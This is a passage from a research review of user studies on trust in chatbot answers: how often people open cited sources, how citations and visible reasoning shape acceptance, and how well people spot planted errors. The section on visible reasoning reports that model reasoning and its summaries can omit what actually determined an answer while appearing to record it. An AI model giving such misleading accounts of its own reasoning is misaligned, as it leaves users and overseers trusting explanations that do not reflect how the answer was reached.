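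How often people open sources depends heavily on the setting. In the think-aloud sessions, with a researcher on the call, people opened sources about 64% of the time. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots but didn't mention the references. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source in only 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results. Many of those searches were probably for things nobody would bother to check.

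People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, which could include people who check very rarely. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods.

Opening a link matters most when the answer is out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers did not faithfully reflect the cited page, compared with 6 of 694 attached to current answers. A tenant given an old notice period would therefore have a good chance of finding the error if she opened the link, but seeing the link without opening it may reassure her. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that readers rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, and that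 five citations did not increase trust further. Randomly chosen citations lowered trust, which suggests that some readers noticed the citations were irrelevant.

Warren and colleagues found much smaller effects when they showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer. Source icons, which people could not open, did not significantly change how accurate the answer seemed. People rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 and 3.78 on a five-point scale). One wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood-pressure drug.

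### Visible reasoning

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but users of the leading companies' chatbots usually see only a summary of it. Both the reasoning and the summary are model output, and researchers have found that they can leave out what determined the answer, even though they can look like a record of how the model reached it.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates, with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. For the second 20 candidates, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three, and the researchers told them that the model did not have it. Participants made each prediction before seeing the advice and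 could then revise their prediction.

With this private information, people agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a short version of its reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw a long version. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. The gains were smaller with reasoning partly because people who saw it were already slightly more accurate with the first 20 candidates.

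The result qualifies the finding that one sentence about a missing input made demand forecasts more accurate. Everyone in the hiring experiment received such a sentence, and seeing the model's reasoning still made them adjust its advice less. Suppose a candidate scores 5 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for personality fit, and Gemini does not see the last rating. It can make a sensible case for hiring her from the first two. A reader who checks that case for mistakes will find none, but the conclusion may still be wrong because of the third rating.

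Seeing a model's reasoning can help people find mistakes in its text. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems. Their 50 participants found the faulty step in 95.5% of cases when the text was a plain series of steps, but in only 57.1% when it began with a plan and then carried it out. They also saw errors in 19.2% of correct solutions with the plan, compared with 7.7% without it. Even so, slightly more of them preferred the plan format. The percentages appear to rest on only about 20 faulty solutions per format, and people asked to look for errors are more alert than ordinary users.

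Such checking is harder when the reader doesn't understand the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. This result is better than the paper's abstract suggests, since the abstract describes reasoning as persuading people whether or not the answer is correct. Showing a justification that another model wrote afterwards raised acceptance of right answers to 74% and of wrong ones to 58%. Showing arguments for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 47%, the lowest of any group, and raised acceptance of right ones to 68%. Each group had only 25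 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Chatbots can also cite steps they actually carried out. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot cited the analysis steps and results behind its claims about a dataset. Readers judged correct claims more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not whether people acted on them.

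All the models in these experiments were weaker than the best ones in use at the end of 2026. If people kept responding as they did in Si and colleagues' experiment, they would judge claims more accurately with a model's explanation than with the passages whenever the model was right about more than roughly 70% of the claims. But people caught GPT-3.5's errors mainly by noticing contradictions, and a better model will probably produce fewer of them.

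### The model's account or the reader's own

The stock allocators saw three weeks of sales figures and had to come up with the explanation about the snow themselves. A chatbot user usually gets a ready-made explanation with the answer. She may also have no prior expectation for the answer to contradict, because she was asking about something she didn't know.

Some people seem to adopt the model's explanation. Si and colleagues' participants often wrote that they had agreed because the explanation looked convincing, and visible reasoning kept people closer to Gemini's advice even after they had made their own decision. Other participants relied on the sources. Among those who saw both passages and an explanation, 63.5% of the people who correctly rejected the explanation relied on the passages. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when the links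 contradicted it.

This evidence does not show which is more common. People can agree with an answer without accepting the reasons for it, and a reader who rejects an answer because a web page gives a different figure may have no idea how the model reached it. None of these experiments asked people to write down how they thought the model had reached its answer. Researchers could show some people only the sources and others only the explanation, ask for that account before the final decision, and then check whether those who blamed a particular source for an error were right.
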